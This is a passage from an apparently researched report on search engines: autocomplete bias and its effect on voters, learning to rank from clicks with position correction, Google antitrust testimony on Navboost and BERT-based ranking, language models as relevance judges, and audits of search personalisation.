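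Google evidently suppresses more completions than Baidu. It gave none for "homeless people" or "Black Americans", probably to avoid promoting stereotypes. The groups for which Baidu gave none included "boomers" and "hipsters", which Chinese searchers may not ask about. Baidu more often answered a sensitive question with a different one, such as "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?" for bisexual people. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether such changes came from moderation or from what people search for.

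The negative shares don't measure how often an ordinary searcher sees an insult. They cover only one question, "Why are they so", which invites complaints. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the suggestions, and it counted "tired" and "busy" for poor people as negative along with "stupid" for old people. The results also show that Google's filters, though strict, let through "materialistic" and "immature" for "females".

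In an earlier study with the same question, *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) collected about 2,000 stereotypes on 274 groups from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Most of the offensive ones came from Yahoo, which suggests that the completions depend a lot on the company. None of the three search engines completed the question with a stereotype about LGBTQ+ people.

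### Suggestions about politicians

Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, collected over 46 million Google suggestions for 793 politicians from ten countries in 2019 and 2020. After Angela Merkel trembled at a public event in June 2019, suggestions about her health appeared in Germany and France but not in Portugal or Dutch-speaking Belgium. Suggestions changed more over time for female politicians and for politicians in their home countries, which Pradel and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater public interest. The pattern could also partly reflect Google's filters, whose effects outsiders can't separate from those of search demand.

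To see more than the first list of suggestions, Haak and Schaer entered the names of 55 German politicians in February 2022, added each letter of the alphabet in turn, and then submitted the resulting suggestions as new queries. This produced 8,899 different suggestions, compared with at most ten for a single name. Women's names brought slightly more political suggestions than men's and slightly fewer about places, with no clear difference in personal ones. These results are weak because the effects only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the study tested several characteristics of a small group of politicians, so one or two such effects could easily be chance.

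### The search suggestion effect

Epstein and four colleagues ran five experiments, which his Senate testimony includes in full, to test whether search suggestions could change votes. They recruited US participants through Mechanical Turk. In the first, 609 people chose from short lists of suggestions for the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, Tim Kaine and Mike Pence. When a suggestion contained "scandal", it got 41.6% of the clicks, about twice the share expected by chance, and 5.8 times as many as a neutral suggestion in the same position. Politics also affected the choice. Liberals picked "Pence scandal" 53.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 22.4%.

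The next three experiments, each with 302 to 1,126 people, confirmed that negative suggestions attract clicks. The effect was stronger when the negative suggestion was near the top of a short list. Epstein and colleagues estimated that a list of four suggestions would steer people most effectively, because a shorter list leads more people to type their own query and a longer one makes the negative suggestion easier to miss.

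The fifth experiment measured the voting preferences of 340 people who knew little about Australian politics. They read short biographies of Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the candidates for prime minister in 2010, and said whom they would vote for. Most then had to click one of four suggestions about one of the candidates in a simulated search engine. A positive suggestion led to results that put pages favouring that candidate first, and a negative one led to the same results in reverse order. Participants could read for up to 15 minutes before stating their preference again.

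| Suggestions shown | Participants | Change in number supporting the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None (results favoured one candidate) | 83 | +39.6% |
| Four positive | 91 | +48.9% |
| Four negative | 82 | −40.5% |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | −7.5% (not significant) |

The single negative suggestion in the last group attracted 45.2% of the clicks and cancelled out the benefit of the other three.

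Epstein and colleagues conclude that suppressing negative suggestions for one candidate can turn an even split among undecided voters into a split of more than 90 to 10. Their figures don't support this. They add 39.6 to 48.9 to get a margin of 88.5 points, but the two numbers come from different groups of people, and the group that produced the 39.6 saw no suggestions. Both numbers are percentage changes in the number of people supporting a candidate, not in the margin. If 50 people in 100 support a candidate, a rise of 48.9% takes the total to about 74, and a fall of 7.5% takes it to about 46. Removing the one negative suggestion therefore added about 28 votes per hundred in this experiment, still a very large effect.

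Most of that effect came from the results. People who saw only positive suggestions shifted about as much as people who saw none, because both groups read the same pages in the same order. The suggestions mainly determined which of two slanted lists a person got. On a real search engine, a query about a scandal might bring up denials and neutral news as well as accusations, and people could ignore the suggestions or search again. Real suggestions also appear only briefly, and many voters already know something about the candidates. The experiment shows that negative suggestions can have a large effect when they lead to one-sided results, but not how many votes they change in an election.

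The experiments grew out of a dispute about the 2016 US presidential election. For "hillary clinton is", Yahoo offered ten negative suggestions, while Google offered only "winning" and "awesome". Google denied favouring any candidate and said it did not show disparaging suggestions with people's names. That rule could explain the Clinton list, but Google has not always followed it: in July 2020 it suggested "trumpisanidiot". A few screenshots are not enough to tell whether the filter failed more often for one side. Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased suggestions and results might have moved 1.48 to 2 million votes to Clinton. Their estimate assumes that Google consistently suppressed negative suggestions for her over months and allowed them for Trump.

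### Do suggestions make queries more alike?

Suggestions may also push people towards common wording. The software favours queries that many people have used, and when some searchers accept them in place of their own words, those queries become more common still. In the *Star Trek* example, 50 people a week give up the query they had in mind. The Integrity Institute's *Search*, a guide to platform design, similarly states that suggestions can affect what people look for in the first place, but it offers no measurements.

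No study seems to have measured whether suggestions make web queries more uniform over time. This would be hard for outside researchers to measure because they would need to know what people would have typed without suggestions. Pradel and colleagues note that people use suggestions mainly to save time or when they are less sure what they are looking for. Someone who was already going to type "san francisco weather" enters the same query by accepting that suggestion, so any effect on wording should occur mainly among people who are undecided.

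Research on writing assistants gives some indirect evidence. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI system offered biased completions. Participants' views moved towards the system's position, both in their text and in a survey afterwards, and most participants didn't notice the bias. Completions can therefore influence what people say they think, but the experiments don't show that participants' wording became more alike, and writing an opinion takes much longer than typing a query.

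Google's *A new era for AI Search* promises a new search box with "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete". A language model can propose questions that nobody has asked. This might make queries more varied, or the model might give millions of people the same well-formed question. No outside audit of these suggestions appears to exist yet.

The closest evidence on how replacing logged queries with generated ones would change search suggestions comes from *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (Liu, Bono and Pierri, 2024). It compares Baidu's completions for 240 social groups, collected in June 2024, with completions of the same questions by two language models, Ernie and Qwen. The models produced a wider range of views than Baidu's suggestions. Qwen and Baidu were negative more often than Ernie, which is Baidu's own model. Generated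 suggestions could therefore be both more varied and less negative, but with Qwen only the variety improved.

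## How ranking systems learn from clicks

A query matches far more pages than anyone will read, so the software has to decide which of several hundred candidates to show first. In learned ranking, which researchers usually call learning to rank, a model does this after training on examples of good and bad orderings. The examples come from paid raters or from click data. Clicks are far more plentiful, but engineers have to separate the effect of a page's quality on clicks from the effect of its position.

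### Training on pairs of pages

For each candidate, the software describes the query and the page together as a list of numbers called features, such as how well the words match, how many sites link to the page and how old it is. A scoring function turns the features into a single number, and the pages appear in order of that number. The simplest scoring function is a weighted sum:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

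It is hard to say what score a page deserves, but much easier to say which of two pages should stand higher. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank Using Gradient Descent*, built a method called RankNet on such pairs. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability that page A belongs above page B:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose there are only two features, word match and links, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 1 and 2. Page A has a word match of 0.8 and a link value of 0.2, so it scores 1.2. Page B has 0.4 and 0.9, so it scores 2.2. The formula gives A a 27% chance of belonging above B, but a rater says it belongs there. Training then raises the weight of word match, where A is stronger, and lowers the weight of links, where B is stronger. Larger errors lead to larger changes. One step might move the weights to 1.15 and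 1.74, which raises the probability to 32%. Over millions of pairs, the weights settle at values that put most pairs in the right order. RankNet scored pages with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and a neural network can also learn that a feature matters for some queries and not for others.

Clicks can also supply the pairs. In *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims proposed that if someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the third should rank above both, since the person probably looked at them first. This avoids crediting the top result for its position. But every pair produced this way places a lower result above a higher one, so a model trained only on these pairs could satisfy all of them by reversing each list.

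Pairs have another weakness, which is that a mistake at the bottom of the page counts as much as one at the top. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) avoids this by giving more weight to the top. As a formula, the measure is

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (highest possible DCG)

Here i is the position. For three results, the divisors are 1, 1.58 and 2. If raters have graded the pages 3, 2 and 1, three of the possible orders score as follows:

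| Grades in the order shown | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 + 1.89 + 1 = 3.89 | 0.82 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 + 0.63 + 1 = 4.63 | 0.97 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76 | 1 |

Moving the best page from second to first place adds about 0.15 to NDCG, and swapping the last two pages then adds less than 0.03. It is hard to train on NDCG directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the order, and therefore NDCG, unchanged. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes the usual workaround. Training still works on pairs, but it multiplies each pair's correction by the amount NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. In the example, the first swap would count more than five times as much as the second.

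A higher score is still only a proxy for usefulness. Eric Lehman, the former Google engineer who described Navboost as a table, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that Google tried to teach its search engineers not to treat their work as a game of maximising metrics. He said there were many ways to raise a metric that would probably not make the search engine more useful to anyone.

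### Correcting for position

A rater's grade doesn't depend on where a page stood in the results, but a click does. The standard correction assumes that a person clicks a link only after looking at it, and that looking depends on position alone:

P(click) = P(looking at the position) × P(click, having looked)

Only the second factor reflects the page, and engineers recover it by dividing the page's click rate by the chance that people look at its position.

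Suppose page A, in first position, gets 300 clicks per 1,000 showings, and page B, in third, gets 160. If everyone looks at the first position but only 40% of people look at the third, B got its 160 clicks from the 400 people who looked at it. The corrected click rates are 0.30 for A and 160/400 = 0.40 for B, so B should move above A.

That conclusion depends on the 40% estimate. If 60% of people actually look at the third position, B's rate is 160/600 = 0.27 and the original order was right. The two pages tie at 53%. Engineers who overestimate how often people skip low positions will promote pages that don't deserve it, and the error doesn't necessarily correct itself. With B on top and A in third position, B would get 267 clicks per 1,000 and A would get 180. The software would still divide by 0.4, estimate A's rate as 0.45, and put A back on top. If it used only the latest batch of clicks,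 the two pages would swap places indefinitely.

The opposite error leaves the existing order unchanged. If 40% is correct but the software assumes 80%, it calculates B's rate as 0.20 and keeps B below A, although B is the better page.

Engineers can measure viewing rates by experiment. They show the same page in first position to some people and in third to others, chosen at random, and compare the click rates. Because the page is the same, the ratio of the click rates gives the ratio of the viewing rates. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2017), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used such swaps on a search engine for scientific papers. They then trained a ranking model, weighting each click in inverse proportion to the viewing rate of its position, so a click in a position that 40% of people look at counted as 2.5 clicks. In a live test, searchers preferred this model's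 results to those of the same kind of model trained on uncorrected clicks.

The correction gets unreliable far down the results page. If only 2% of people look at a position, each click there counts as 50, so a few accidental clicks can raise a bad page's ranking. Engineers can cap the weights, but a cap brings back part of the bias. Viewing rates also differ between queries. Someone who types the name of a bank probably stops at the first link, while someone comparing hotels reads on. The correction also assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result. This assumption fails if people trust the first result because it is first, since they then judge the same page more favourably there than in third position.

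Even without position bias, a click would be a noisy signal. Google's engineers generally treat long clicks as better than short ones, but Lehman testified that the length of a click is only weakly related to how relevant the page is. A person who wants a phone number may find it in a few seconds and leave satisfied. A video can keep someone on a page for five minutes partly because it includes requests to subscribe.

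Clicks are also only as informed as the descriptions people see before clicking. Lehman said that if a results page showed ten links with no titles or text, the clicks would be random and meaningless. A description that makes a page look relevant when it isn't wastes the searcher's time and adds a misleading click to the log.

### What the antitrust case revealed about Google

Despite these problems, Google built much of its ranking on clicks. Lehman described this frankly in slides for colleagues, which the US Department of Justice put in evidence. One slide begins, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." According to his notes, Google's software hardly analysed documents beyond some basic checks. Instead, it recorded how people reacted to a page and treated a positive reaction as a sign that the page was good. Lehman said that this, grossly simplified, was the source of Google's magic.

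The slides compare the process to mathematical induction. Each searcher benefits from the responses of earlier searchers and leaves responses that help later ones. Lehman concluded that Google had to design its pages to learn from users as well as serve them. He also noted that the method fails, and the company looks "stupid", when a page is new, has recently changed or rarely appears in results.

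Lehman was more guarded in court. When a lawyer showed him another of his slides, which described learning from logs as "the main mechanism behind ranking", he asked the lawyer to remember its audience and the situation. He said the slide described Google around 2020, and that an important machine-learning system introduced later used no user data. In its 2024 ruling on Google's liability, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still called user data a critical input at every stage of the search process, a finding it quoted in its 2025 opinion. Neither the slides nor the ruling shows how much Google depends on clicks now.

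Navboost is the plainest example of memorised reactions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Nayak dated it to around 2005 or earlier and insisted that it was "by no means the only factor" in choosing candidates for the later stages, because many pages have no clicks. Until 2017, Navboost's table covered 18 months of searches. Google then shortened it to 13 months after side-by-side comparisons by raters and a live test. The company evidently judged that the oldest five months added little, though a test on average traffic could easily miss a loss on queries people type only a few times a year.

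Google was slow to add learned models, which can handle queries missing from the table. Nayak testified that in its early years the company held a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers must understand in detail how their systems work (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). Kim was still defending this approach in 2025.

RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a query, changed this in 2015. It represents each word as a vector of perhaps 128 or 256 numbers, so that "dolphin" is very close to "porpoise", fairly close to "SeaWorld" and far from "Paris". Two queries that differ only by a synonym therefore have similar representations, so if a page is known to suit one, RankBrain will probably rate it well for the other too. Nayak could not remember any other single launch that had improved search quality as much.

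RankBrain treated a query as a bag of words, ignoring their order, so "dog bites man" looked much like "man bites dog". Google's researchers addressed this in 2018 with BERT, a language model that reads each word in the context of the others. In "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", BERT places "it" close to "animal". If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" should move towards "road".

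Google used BERT to build DeepRank, which reorders the candidates left after the earlier stages. Nayak's example was the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Before DeepRank, Google returned a reasonable page about filling prescriptions. Afterwards, it also found a government page that addressed the actual question, whether a friend or relative may collect a patient's prescription. The example comes from Google's own launch report, so it was probably chosen to show a success.

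DeepRank is harder to inspect than a hand-written signal. According to the notes of Kim's call, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Google uses eDeepRank to try to break the model's output into components that engineers can read. Nayak said in his own call that parts of DeepRank's output could be matched to signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two kinds of signal gave better results than before.

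RankEmbed, Google's vector-based method of retrieving pages, works at an earlier stage. The 2025 opinion says that RankEmbed and its BERT-based successor learn from a sample of 70 days of search logs and from raters' scores. Lehman testified that RankEmbed used a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and gave better results.

Nayak's accounts of RankEmbed don't fully agree. In call notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, he said that Google had trained it on a sample from a single month and that it could do poorly on rare queries. Under oath in 2023, he had said that the BERT version particularly helped with rare queries. The two statements may refer to different versions, and a model can improve results for rare queries a good deal and still handle them worse than common ones. But the statements also served different purposes, since by 2025 Google was arguing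 that rivals could imitate its search engine with a modest amount of data and had a reason to stress how little RankEmbed needed.

Both accounts suggest that learned models make better use of each click than a table does. The court found that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the 13 months of data Navboost uses, so Google gathers such data about 16 times as fast. That gap matters far less for a model that needs a hundredth as much data than for a table, where the data on each query comes only from people who typed it.

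Google deliberately kept most of this from outsiders. In one slide, Lehman told colleagues not to discuss the use of clicks in search except with people who needed to know and would keep quiet about it. He described Google's public position as "debatable." Lehman explained to the court that Google acknowledged using clicks to evaluate its results but tried to avoid confirming that it used them for ranking, because a clear statement might have encouraged people to fake clicks. He added that nearly everyone in the industry knew anyway and that such attacks were already under way, so the secrecy seems to have had little benefit. It also left researchers and the public to argue about bias in search without an official account of what determined much of the ranking.

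### How an early lead lasts

Suppose two new pages answer a query equally well, and anyone who looks at either has a 30% chance of clicking it. The software has no clicks yet and happens to put page A first and page B second. If everyone looks at the first position and 60% of people look at the second, 1,000 searches bring A 300 clicks and B 180. As with the currency converters, raw clicks seem to confirm the order. At 1,000 searches a month, A leads by 1,440 clicks after a year, only because the software happened to put it first.

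Discarding old data doesn't help B, because the data that replaces it was also collected with A on top. B can overtake A only if more than half of the people who look at B click it, compared with 30% for A. So even a much better page can stay in second place for as long as the software relies on raw clicks.

With the right correction for position, the two pages are rated equally and A's lead stops growing. If B is slightly better, though, the software may take a very long time to discover it. If B's true rate is 32% instead of 30%, the software needs about 6,400 searches before the difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. A popular query reaches that number within hours, but one that ten people type each month would take 53 years, and a 13-month table would never hold more than 130 searches for it. Click data can therefore seldom show which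 of two decent pages is better for a rare query, so their order depends on other signals or on clicks from similar queries.

One remedy is to give unproven pages some exposure by moving a few of them up the list at random. This makes current results slightly worse, but some of those pages turn out to be good and improve later results. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) studied this approach using mathematical analysis and simulation, and found that a modest amount of randomness raised overall quality. However, people who search while an experiment is running get the worse results, and a search engine could hardly justify random results for a query about a drug overdose.

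Real lock-in is probably weaker than in the example of pages A and B, because Google also considers links, text and raters' judgements. The best experimental evidence on how much chance can affect popularity comes from music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download them. Some participants could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and these were divided among eight copies of the site, each with its own counts. Popular songs became more popular when people could see the counts, and different songs became the most popular in different copies. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

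People choosing music may treat popularity as a recommendation, but people using a search engine never see the click counts and often know what they need, so an unhelpful page in first place will quickly disappoint them. The music finding is therefore most relevant to queries with many acceptable answers, where searchers can't easily tell that a better page was available.

### Does search concentrate attention?

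Cho and Roy (2004) argued in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* that search engines concentrate attention on a small part of the web, because popular pages rank higher and high-ranking pages become more popular. They followed web pages over seven months and found that the 20% with the most incoming links received about 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none. In their mathematical model, a new page took tens of times longer to become widely known when people found pages only through a popularity-based search engine than when they followed links at random.

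The link counts alone don't show that search engines were responsible, because well-known pages also attract links from people who found them in other ways. The model isolates the effect of search, but it assumes that everyone sees the same list, ordered by popularity.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) dropped that assumption in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* and came to the opposite conclusion. They looked at how a site's traffic rises with its number of incoming links, k, assuming that

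traffic ∝ k^γ

If people only followed links at random, γ would be about 1, so a site with ten times the links would get ten times the traffic. If everyone relied on a search engine with a single popularity ranking, γ would be about 1.8, and the larger site would get about 63 times the traffic. In real data, γ was about 0.8, so the larger site got only about six times the traffic, less than either model predicted.

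They attributed this to the variety of queries. A famous site can rank first only in results where it appears, and a search for how to repair a particular accordion returns few famous sites. Search therefore sends people to specialised pages they would probably never reach by following links. This is a convincing objection to the single-list model, but the comparison is between whole sites, so it can't show whether the best accordion page ranks first among the pages that match.

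*The Few-Get-Richer* (2019), by Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, shows that ranking by popularity can also favour a minority. Suppose 70 readers in 100 prefer one kind of news site and 30 prefer another, but there are 18 sites of the first kind and only two of the second. The larger group's clicks are spread over more sites, so each gets about four, while each of the smaller group's sites gets 15. The two minority sites rise to the top, where they also attract people who mostly click whatever comes first. Germano and colleagues demonstrated the effect mathematically and tested it on people in an online experiment.

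These findings are compatible. Search can spread attention over more sites than browsing does across all queries, while concentrating attention within a single query on the pages that got ahead, which may not be the ones most people would prefer. The traffic data come from the early web, before smartphones and learned ranking. Models such as RankBrain could have weakened the concentration within a query by finding good pages that have no clicks, or strengthened it by ranking pages that are popular for one query higher for similar queries. Finding out which happened would require Google's logs from before and after such a launch.

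### Language models as raters and rankers

Language models can do part of the paid raters' work. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft collected careful feedback from real searchers and chose the language model and instructions whose labels agreed with it best. The model could then label as many results as they liked. Its labels were as accurate as those of human labellers and as useful for identifying the best ranking systems. But rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could alter the accuracy unpredictably, so the team still considered high-quality human labels necessary as a check.

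Language models can also do the ranking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, gave GPT-4 a query and a batch of numbered passages and asked it to list the numbers in order of relevance. For long lists, the software started at the bottom and worked up in overlapping batches, so that a good passage near the end could reach the top. GPT-4 matched or beat specialised models on standard tests. Running a model of that size for every search takes a lot of computation, which Nayak also mentioned as a consideration in Google's redesign. Sun and colleagues showed that a much smaller model could learn from a large model's orderings.

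These models also have biases, including a position bias similar to the one in clicks. The order in which a language model receives passages affects the order in which it ranks them. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reduced this effect by shuffling the passages several times, having the model rank them each time and combining the rankings. This is much easier than correcting clicks for position, because an engineer can show a model the same list in twenty different orders but can't do that with a person who searches once.

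A model that labels relevance can also label a passage relevant just because it contains the query's words. In *LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) inserted query words into passages that did not answer the query, including passages of random words, and found that many models became more likely to label them relevant. Early search engines had the same weakness, and publishers exploited it by stuffing pages with popular search terms. If a company trained its ranking system on such labels, this tactic could work again.

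Using language models both to label training data and to grade the resulting rankings makes mistakes harder to detect. If a labelling model gives an extra grade to any page that repeats the question in its first sentence, a ranking model trained on those labels will learn to put such pages first. Its NDCG will rise because the score is calculated from the same labels, but searchers won't benefit. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin found that language models used as judges significantly favoured rankings produced by other language models. The judges also had trouble distinguishing systems with only slight differences in real performance. That is a serious limitation for a company like Google, where most proposed changes to the ranking are small.

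Clarke and Dietz argued in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that the circularity is a flaw in the method that won't disappear as models improve. Anyone who knows which model will judge a ranking can use the same model to produce it, and the ranking will then score well almost by definition. Human labels prevent this only if the company keeps collecting new ones.

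It is less clear whether these systems favour text written by a language model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that neural ranking models tended to place a machine-written version of a passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. Balog and colleagues found no evidence of bias related to AI-written text in language models acting as judges, though they called that part of their work preliminary. Both results may be right, because they concern different kinds of model. If so, a ranking model could favour machine-written pages even when the language model that grades its rankings does not.

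## How much search results are personalised

Search results are personalised when the same query returns different results depending on who is searching. A ranking trained on everyone's clicks can still give everyone the same list. According to *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), Google offered personalised search as a separate product in 2004, merged it into its main search engine in 2005 and extended it to people without accounts in 2009. How much personalisation changes results is harder to establish, partly because results also vary for reasons unrelated to the searcher.

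### What the software can know about the searcher

Location is the most obvious input to personalisation. A search for "pizza" brings up different restaurants in New York and Boston. Search engines estimate a person's location partly from their internet address, and the estimate can be wrong. Nine of 22 machines that Hannák and colleagues rented in a Virginia data centre received links to British sites, probably because a database listed their addresses as being in the United Kingdom.

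Language can change a results page even more. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018), in *What did you see?*, describe a user near Paris who searched for the German party AfD and got a mix of pages about the party and pages of French organisations with the same initials. The type of device can also matter, since Navboost stores clicks from different devices separately.

Earlier queries in the same session can affect the results of later ones. In 2012, Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, and the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. After a search for "test", the query "touring" returned pages about the Turing test. When the two searches were less than ten minutes apart, only about seven of the ten results matched those of someone who had searched for "touring" alone. The effect disappeared after ten minutes. It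 occurred with and without a Google account, but not on Bing.

An account gives the search engine a longer history to draw on. Google's setting for this history, Web & App Activity, covers what people do in Search, Maps and other services. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the activity a person keeps gives them "more personalised experiences, like faster searches". That could mean better query completions without a change in the order of links. People also provide some facts about themselves, such as the age and gender they enter when they open an account.

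In 2011, Google listed language, location, search history and connections on Google+, then its social network, as inputs to its results. Microsoft announced the same year that Bing would use location and earlier searches, and in 2013 it added links shared by a person's Facebook friends. Google's settings still include a switch for search personalisation. Neither company has published how much weight each input gets.

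### How a profile changes the order

One way to use a profile is to blend it with the ordinary ranking. Rashed, Said and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Web Search Engines Results for Personalization and User Tracking*, summarise experiments by Speretta and Gauch, who built profiles of people's interests from their past queries and measured how well each page matched them. A simple version of such a blend is

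S = (1 − α)R + αM

Here R is the page's ordinary score, M is its match with the profile, and α is the weight of the profile.

Suppose a birdwatcher searches for "crane". A page about construction cranes has an ordinary score of 0.7 and a profile match of 0.1, while a page about the bird has an ordinary score of 0.6 and a profile match of 0.9. If the profile's weight, α, is 0.1, the construction page ranks first, by 0.64 to 0.63. If α is 0.2, the bird page ranks first, by 0.66 to 0.58. The order changes when α exceeds about 0.11. If the construction page's ordinary score were 0.9, α would have to exceed about 0.27. A profile with a small weight therefore mostly affects the order of pages with similar ordinary scores, which are common for ambiguous queries and rare when one page is clearly the best answer.

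In Speretta and Gauch's tests, the result people selected ranked 33% better with a profile built from thirty queries. But the experiments used few queries, and nothing suggests that Google or Bing uses this exact formula. A search engine can also use personal information before it retrieves any pages, by adding the searcher's city to the query. A language model that writes an answer can receive personal details as text along with the question.

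### Separating personalisation from noise

Two people who send the same query may get different results for reasons other than personalisation. Google may have updated its index between the two searches. The queries may have gone to data centres with slightly different copies of the index, or one person may have been part of a live test of a new ranking.

Hannák and colleagues dealt with this by sending identical queries at the same moment, to the same data centre, and by adding a matched pair of accounts. The two accounts in the pair have the same settings and history, so any difference between their results is noise. The researchers then compare a real user with one of the pair and count only the excess. With invented numbers:

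| Comparison | Positions that differ, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Real user and matched account A | 250 |
| Matched accounts A and B | 130 |
| Excess | 120 (12%) |

Without the matched pair, an auditor would report that personalisation affected 25% of results, about twice the right figure. The subtraction is slightly too low, because noise and personalisation sometimes change the same position and the auditor counts only one difference. If the two are independent, the true share p satisfies

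0.25 = 1 − (1 − 0.13)(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.14.

The count also depends on how a study defines a difference. Hannák and colleagues compared results position by position. If Google inserts a local shop in third place, every link below it moves down one, so eight of the ten positions differ, though only the link that was tenth is gone. The percentage of positions that change can therefore be much larger than the percentage of pages that disappear.

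### What the audits found

In autumn 2012 and spring 2013, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts. Each person's browser ran 80 searches, and the researchers ran every search at the same time from two fresh accounts. Beyond the differences between the two fresh accounts, 11.7% of results differed on Google and 15.8% on Bing. Results changed more towards the bottom of the page, as would be expected if insertions push other links down. On Google, the most personalised queries included shop names such as "gap" and political terms such as "human rights", while results for queries like "what is gout" hardly varied. The researchers read through the most personalised Google results and found that most of the differences came from location.

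The 11.7% figure for Google could be too low or too high, because the recruits and the fresh accounts used different versions of the site. The recruits' searches had to go through an unencrypted version, which switched off some kinds of personalisation, so the true figure could be higher. But the fresh accounts used the encrypted version, and a pilot test found small, consistent differences between the two versions even with no personal history involved, so part of the 11.7% may not be personalisation.

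To find out which inputs mattered, the team created accounts that differed in one respect at a time and had them run 120 queries a day for 30 days. Location clearly affected the results. The team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two lists share divided by the number of distinct links across the two. Two lists of ten that share nine links score 9/11, or 0.82. Across ten US states, the average was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing, roughly as if one link differed on half of Google's pages and on 70% of Bing's. Logging in to Google changed the order of results but not which links appeared.

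Age, gender and the choice of desktop browser made no measurable difference, and neither did a history of searches, clicks or browsing. To test history, some accounts searched every day for sites popular with a particular age group, income level or ethnicity, others also clicked on the results, and on Google a third set browsed such sites. In the most direct test, each account ran 24 news searches a day and always clicked on the same outlet, such as Fox News, if it was in the top ten. After 30 days, the outlet ranked almost exactly where it did for an account that had clicked on nothing. Real people have much longer and richer histories, so the result doesn't rule out slower effects, but a search engine that readily adjusted to users' political preferences should have responded to such a consistent pattern.

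In the German study, more than 1,500 volunteers installed a browser extension before the federal election of September 2017. The extension searched Google every few hours for seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the results to Krafft and colleagues. When two volunteers' browsers searched for a politician at the same time, the results differed in one or two of about nine links. For a party, between two and four links differed.

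Many of the differing links led to parties' local branches. When the researchers removed the clearly regional ones, the difference for the Greens fell from 3.1 links to 1.0, and for the Christian Democrats (CDU) from 3.6 to 1.8. It barely changed for the AfD, at 2.0, or for the CDU's Bavarian sister party, at 3.4. Even these figures are upper limits on personalisation, because the study had no matched accounts to rule out other causes. One user got three news stories about a politician at midnight and none at four in the morning, with no obvious personal reason. The researchers also discarded lists made up mostly of foreign websites, which excluded some of the people whose results differed most.

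Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019) reach a much more worrying figure in *You can't see what you can't see*, concluding that personalisation may hide up to 20% of relevant information. Thirty public officials in New Zealand each ran two work-related searches on their own computers. The researchers repeated the searches on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with no search history, and through Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results without identifying the user. They then asked the officials to rate all the results. Relevant links that appeared only on the virtual machine made up 7.3% of links for one query and 6% for the other. For Startpage, the shares were 16.7% and 20.3%.

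The 20% figure doesn't isolate personalisation. Startpage is a separate service, and the researchers reached it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is, so its results lost their connection to New Zealand, which is a serious loss for an official looking up local rules. The virtual machine kept the New Zealand location and produced a third as many missing links, but the study describes no matched pair to show how many of those were noise. The officials also rated the same link differently in 16% to 20% of cases.

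"Missed" is also misleading, because each list had ten places and another link replaced any that dropped out. For the query they had used before, the officials rated 3.8 of Startpage's ten links irrelevant, compared with 2.6 on their own computers. The ordinary results seem to have been at least as useful to them as Startpage's.

The three studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, since each measured something different:

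| Study | What it compared | Result | What the result includes besides interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannák and colleagues | Real users and fresh accounts, minus noise | 11.7% of positions on Google | Location, links pushed down |
| Krafft and colleagues | Pairs of volunteers | 1–4 of about 9 links | Location, noise |
| Lai and Luczak-Roesch | Office computers and anonymous searches | 6–20% of links relevant but missing | Location, noise, a different service |

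Location is part of every result, and no study found a large effect that could only have come from a person's interests. According to Lai and Luczak-Roesch, a 2018 audit of political searches by Robertson, Lazer and Wilson found fairly little personalisation, with more for people who were signed in to Google or regularly used its parent company's products.

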